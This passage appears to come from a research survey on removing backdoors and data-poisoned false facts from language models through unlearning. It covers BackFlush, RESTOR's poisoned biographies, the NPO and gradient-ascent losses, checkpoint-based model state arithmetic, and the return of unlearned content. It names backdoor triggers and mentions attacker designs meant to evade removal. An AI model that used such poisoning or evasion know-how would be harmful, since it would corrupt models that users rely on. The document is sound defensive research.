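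Differences between triggers could matter too. All eight of Bouger and colleagues' triggers were strings of three rare words, so a model could have learned to ignore that pattern. In a small extra test, they replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They note that these two backdoors were not the pair most likely to affect each other. Iwahana and colleagues' results for style and sentence structure are more encouraging, but only for backdoors with the same purpose.

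Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report in *BackFlush* that the planted material does not have to be a backdoor. Their method teaches the model harmless science questions, then makes it unlearn them by reversing the direction of its internal representation of each question. They also train on ordinary trivia questions throughout to preserve what the model knows. Across three models, this reduced the success rate of unknown backdoors from 93–99% to about 1%. The method from *Backdoor Collapse* left it at 13–27% in the same test.

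If this result holds, it removes the main limitation of dummy backdoors, but the experiment needs a better control. It does not include a model trained only on the trivia questions, so it does not show how much the science questions contributed. The paper also gives inconsistent model sizes. Its text lists Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion parameters, but its results table lists versions with 8 and 7 billion.

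An attacker who expects this kind of defence could also try to avoid it. Bouger and colleagues warn that someone could design a backdoor whose removal requires internal changes very different from those that remove common backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against such an attack.

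## Undoing false facts learned from poisoned documents

Poisoned text can do harm without a trigger if it contains false claims. Suppose a language model correctly identifies Aaron Burr as a politician, then trains on passages that describe him as a basketball player. If unlearning only suppresses the answer "basketball player", the model may output "musician" instead. A model that had never trained on the passages would output "politician", so unlearning has removed the poison's effect only if the model gives that answer again.

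Model editing, which rewrites individual facts in a model, could restore the correct answer. But Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that editing requires knowing which fact to correct, and after a large poisoning nobody may know which facts the model now gets wrong. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, tested whether unlearning can restore correct facts when the method receives only the false documents.

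### 1,051 facts about 50 people

The facts, such as birthplace, occupation and awards, came from Wikidata, a public database. Llama-3 8B answered 65.84% of them correctly. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one person, so each false fact appeared about 60 times. Most versions of the passages also contained true facts about unrelated subjects, such as countries and buildings. Rezaei and colleagues trained the model further on the passages, then gave the same passages to each unlearning method as the forget set. The retain set was ordinary web text chosen to contain nothing about the 50 people.

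When the original model knew a fact and the poisoned model gets it wrong, unlearning can have three outcomes:

- **Recovered:** the model gives the correct answer again.
- **Forgotten but still wrong:** the model drops the poisoned answer and gives a different wrong one.
- **Unchanged:** the model still gives the poisoned answer.

In one example, the poisoned model called Nelson Mandela a musician, and after gradient ascent it called him a writer. GPT-3.5, which marked the answers, counted "writer" as wrong, so this is the second outcome. (The marking was harsh, since the list of accepted answers included "autobiographer". GPT-3.5's marks were right in 94 of 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand.)

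Two features of the experiment make recovery easier than it would be in practice. First, the researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on 100 of the correct facts, although they trained no method on any correct facts. Second, both the poisoning and the unlearning changed the model only through LoRA modules, so the poison's entire effect was a small addition to unchanged weights. Poison learned during pretraining could not be separated from the rest of the model in this way.

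### Gradient ascent, KL and NPO

The study compared three methods, each combined with ordinary training on the retain set. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the false passages. The KL method maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions and the poisoned model's at every position in those passages. Any change from the poisoned model's predictions increases this divergence, whether or not it brings them closer to the truth.

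"KL" often means nearly the opposite. In the experiments in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues use it for a penalty added to gradient ascent to keep the model's predictions on the *retain* set close to the original ones. They also doubt that maximising divergence on the forget set is a good aim, because the best unlearned models in their tests had diverged only moderately.

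Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the gentler relative of gradient ascent that REM uses on image classifiers. It comes from a way of training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with the preferred response left out. Let r be the current probability of a text divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss to minimise is

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the engineer sets. To find the gradient, write ℓ for the logarithm of the current probability and ℓ₀ for its starting value, so that r^β = e^(β(ℓ − ℓ₀)). Differentiating the loss with respect to ℓ gives

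weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

NPO's gradient is therefore the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by this weight. With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. In gradient ascent, the weight stays at 1. A smaller β makes the weight fall more slowly. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.89 when the text is a tenth as likely, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

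Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, in logistic regression, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The proof assumes that the forget-set examples have little in common. They also tested language models on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only the NPO variants produced answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from a retrained model's. Gradient ascent with the KL penalty failed this test.

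Zhang, Lin and colleagues compute r from the probability of a whole answer, while *RESTOR* computes a separate r for each token. The difference matters for long texts. If β = 1 and every token in a 280-token passage becomes 1% less likely, r for the whole passage is about 0.06 and most of the push is gone, but r for each token is 0.99 and the push has hardly changed.

### Which methods restored the facts

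The table shows the percentage of all the facts that the model answered correctly. The original model's score was 65.84%.

| Unrelated true facts per passage | Poisoned | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46 | 49.32 | 62.10 | 63.12 |
| 5 | 50.71 | 42.17 | 45.16 | 64.92 |
| 10 | 49.35 | 32.73 | 41.80 | 62.80 |
| 15 | 50.36 | 34.85 | 47.52 | 63.95 |
| 20 | 45.72 | 35.29 | 41.95 | 63.41 |
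| 25 | 44.45 | 38.03 | 44.65 | 63.91 |

NPO brought accuracy back close to its original level every time. Gradient ascent always left the model less accurate than the poison had, and KL usually did too. The results for passages with 20 unrelated facts show why. The last column gives the share of facts that the model retained after poisoning but lost during unlearning.

| Method | Recovered (%) | Forgotten but still wrong (%) | Unchanged (%) | Surviving facts lost (%) |
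|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.40 | 20.21 | 6.38 | 3.65 |
| KL | 39.23 | 49.72 | 11.05 | 26.26 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.28 | 66.31 | 12.41 | 32.12 |

A test that only checked whether the false answers had gone would rate all three methods as similar, with success rates from 88% to 94%. In the other versions with at least 10 unrelated facts, NPO recovered 64% to 70% of the lost facts, KL 25% to 31% and gradient ascent 18% to 19%. (The KL figures seem to cover fewer facts. In the table above, its first three percentages fit a total of 181, while those of the other two methods fit 282.)

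NPO's overall accuracy makes the restoration look slightly better than it was. The accuracy of 63.41% is 96% of the original model's, but judging by the outcome figures, the model after NPO was right on only about 87% of the facts the original model had known. Its other correct answers were on facts that the original model got wrong.

Rezaei and colleagues also compared the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers. Gradient ascent and NPO both reduced the probability of the false answers to about its original level. NPO restored the probability of the correct answers, whereas gradient ascent shifted more probability to other plausible but wrong answers.

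### Unrelated text and original confidence

Adding true but unrelated facts to the passages made the poison more damaging, perhaps because the passages were longer and more varied. It also interfered with unlearning. When the forget set contained only short passages with the false facts, accuracy in the 20-fact case rose from 41.95% to 57.67% with KL and from 35.29% to 47.51% with gradient ascent, but fell slightly with NPO, from 63.41% to 60.48%. One likely reason is that most of a mixed passage is harmless, so raising the loss on all of it damages things the model should keep, including grammar and true facts.

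Unlearning was more likely to restore a correct fact if the original model had known that kind of fact well. Citizenship and languages usually came back, while causes of death and awards mostly did not. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the poisoned model gives the false answer a probability of 0.6 and the true one 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over many others. If unlearning lowers the false answer to 0.06 and the others keep their proportions, the true answer rises to 0.47 and becomes the most likely. But if the true answer started at 0.05 and another wrong answer at 0.15, that wrong answer becomes the most likely, at 0.35, so the model forgets the poisoned answer but still gets the fact wrong.

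This explanation holds only if the model retained the true answers after poisoning, and one result suggests that it often did. When the researchers planted false facts about 25 people, accuracy on questions about them fell from 66.31% to 48.66%, but it also fell from 64.97% to 50.32% for 25 people the passages never mentioned. The model had apparently learned to answer certain kinds of question wrongly, rather than replacing each person's facts one by one. A general tendency like this may be easier to undo than 1,051 separate errors.

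All three methods failed on a different kind of corruption. Rezaei and colleagues took 3,107 Wikipedia passages and replaced common names with those of five famous people. Charles and James, for instance, became Bob Marley. Accuracy on the five people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%, and no method raised it above 32.41%. The passages linked each person to many unrelated contexts instead of repeating a fixed set of false answers, which gives unlearning a less specific target.

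### Does the fading push explain NPO's success?

The fading weight is plausibly part of the explanation, because it lets NPO stop near the point where the true answer has overtaken the false one, while gradient ascent continues and damages whatever shares the same parameters. NPO lost 3.65% of the surviving facts, compared with 32.12% for gradient ascent, which fits this account. The success of *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* with gradient ascent that stops early also fits.

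But the weight determines only how strongly NPO pushes the model away from the false answer, and nothing in NPO's loss favours the true answer over other alternatives. Gradient ascent can also work. With passages from a second recipe, in which GPT-4 wrote the unrelated text first and then inserted the false facts, gradient ascent raised accuracy from 39.79% to 53.26% in the 20-fact case, and KL raised it to 56.98%. NPO was still the best at 62.05%, but by a much smaller margin. The methods also differed in learning rate, number of epochs and emphasis on the retain set, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight. A direct test would vary β alone, or measure accuracy after every step of gradient ascent to see whether it rises before it falls. Rezaei and colleagues say that the reasons for the methods' success or failure need more analysis.

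NPO's advantage has also not held up well on other models. With Mistral 7B, it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same lead author, repeated the test on two newer models. NPO raised accuracy only from 44.31% to 48.45% on one and lowered it from 37.60% to 34.73% on the other. The loss function was the same, so the fading weight cannot be enough to restore accuracy.

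Results also depend on when the model learned the material. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same four datasets in different orders, then made them unlearn one. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, an epoch of NPO lowered the log probability of the unwanted responses by 2.2 to 3.4 when the model had trained on other datasets afterwards, but by only 0.7 when it had learned them last. They also proved that, for linear models, gradient ascent on the forget set alone drives two models with different training orders apart exponentially, so at most one of them can match a given retrained model. The proof does not cover methods that also train on a retain set, as in *RESTOR*.

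### Using a checkpoint from before the poison

Developers routinely save copies of a model during training. If one predates the poison, it can show what the poison changed. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues use this in model state arithmetic (MSA):

1. Take a checkpoint θ₀ from before the model saw the poisoned documents.
2. Fine-tune it on those documents to get θ₁.
3. Subtract the change from the final model: θ_new = θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀).

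CUTS and Task Vector do the same subtraction, but fine-tune the final model instead of an old checkpoint. The earlier two-weight model shows why the starting point matters. Its poisoned weights are (1, 1) and the correct ones are (1, 0). The poisoned model already fits the poisoned example perfectly, so training on it again changes nothing and there is nothing to subtract. Starting from an untrained checkpoint at (0, 0), the same training leads to (0, 1). Subtracting that change from (1, 1) gives the correct weights, (1, 0), even though the checkpoint had not learned the clean example.

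The table gives accuracy on the *RESTOR* facts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 64.80 | 49.76 |
| Poisoned | 44.31 | 37.60 |
| NPO | 48.45 | 34.73 |
| Task Vector | 44.50 | 38.47 |
| MSA, last checkpoint before the poison | 63.95 | 47.80 |
| MSA, earliest checkpoint tested | 59.40 | 45.67 |

The results with the last checkpoint are less impressive than they look. These models trained on the poisoned documents last, so that checkpoint is the never-poisoned model, and repeating the same training from it should produce nearly the same change. The bottom row is better evidence because it uses the earliest checkpoint. For OLMo, that checkpoint had seen 500 billion tokens, about 3.5 trillion tokens before the poison, and MSA still recovered two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

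MSA also worked when useful training followed the unwanted data. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama was trained on data about the TOFU authors and then on 20 million tokens of web text. MSA with a checkpoint from before the author data reduced the model's correct answers about those authors to the level of a model never trained on them, without harming its answers about other authors. A checkpoint from after the author data worked less well. When the author data appeared twice in training, checkpoints from before its first appearance worked best. A developer therefore has to know which documents are poisoned and when each one first entered training.

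On some tasks, unlearning with a very old checkpoint removes more of the knowledge the model should keep. After unlearning some TOFU authors, OLMo correctly answered 64% of questions about the other authors when the method used the 500-billion-token checkpoint, and 85% when it used one from much later in pretraining.

Earlier methods also used a model's history. Amnesiac machine learning stores the weight changes from every batch that might later need removing, which would take far too much storage for a large language model. Rewind-to-Delete goes back to a checkpoint and retrains on the retain set, which comes with a guarantee but takes more compute the more data there is to keep. According to Qiu and colleagues, some researchers apply the SISA scheme to small added modules, so they store and retrain only those modules. This works for poison in fine-tuning data.

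A model can also unlearn by imitating an earlier checkpoint. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small models two sets of invented facts and then tried to remove one. One of their methods trains the model to predict the unwanted text as the earlier checkpoint would, while preserving its other predictions. Restoring the checkpoint itself would have erased the other set of facts too. The imitation method and task-vector subtraction came about twice as close to a retrained model as gradient ascent and NPO.

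But how closely a model matched the retrained one depended on the wording of the test. When Yang and Yeung rephrased the facts, 77% to 87% of the models produced by imitation, gradient ascent or NPO still showed some knowledge of them. Methods that directly edit the weights removed the facts more reliably across phrasings, but did more damage to the facts that should have stayed. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

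### Whether removed content comes back

A repaired model will probably be trained further, and recent studies show that this can restore content that unlearning seemed to have removed, even if the new training text does not contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel and reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters.

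Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that whether harmless fine-tuning restores unlearned content depends more on the sentence form of the new text than on its topic, the usual explanation. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten authors from the TOFU benchmark, fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets, and then asked for the authors' full names. The first set had other questions about the same ten authors. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set restored no names, even though its text contained them, while the second set restored names after a few updates. The second set did not contain the missing names, so the model must have kept them. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO but was also the easiest to reverse.

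They also reran an earlier benchmark that had pointed to topic as the cause. When they fine-tuned on each set for the same number of steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the characters. Rewriting the forget set in varied sentence forms before unlearning made the content much less likely to return.

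Some removed content can return without any new information. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tried three recovery techniques on models unlearned with NPO and reports recovery rates of 31% to 82% on questions about single facts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers a possible reason. The unlearning it studied hardly changed the model's internal representations in the first two-thirds of the layers and mostly altered those in the later layers. The removed facts may therefore remain in the earlier layers, although the similarity of the representations before and after unlearning does not prove this.

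This persistence applies to both the true and the false answers. NPO could restore the truth in *RESTOR* only because 3,000 false passages had not erased it. The false answers may survive unlearning in the same way, but *RESTOR* did not test whether further training might bring them back. Training on biographies of other people would be a natural test, since they have the same form as the poisoned passages. When unlearning restores the correct answer, that answer competes with the false one, and later training on accurate text should reinforce it. This advantage is missing when unlearning suppresses the false answer but the model still gets the fact wrong.

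As with erased concepts, a fair test needs a control model that was never poisoned and gets the same further training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) used this kind of control on knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent people, places and the relations between them as lists of numbers. After an update, the forgotten facts became easier to retrieve even from the control, which had been retrained without them.
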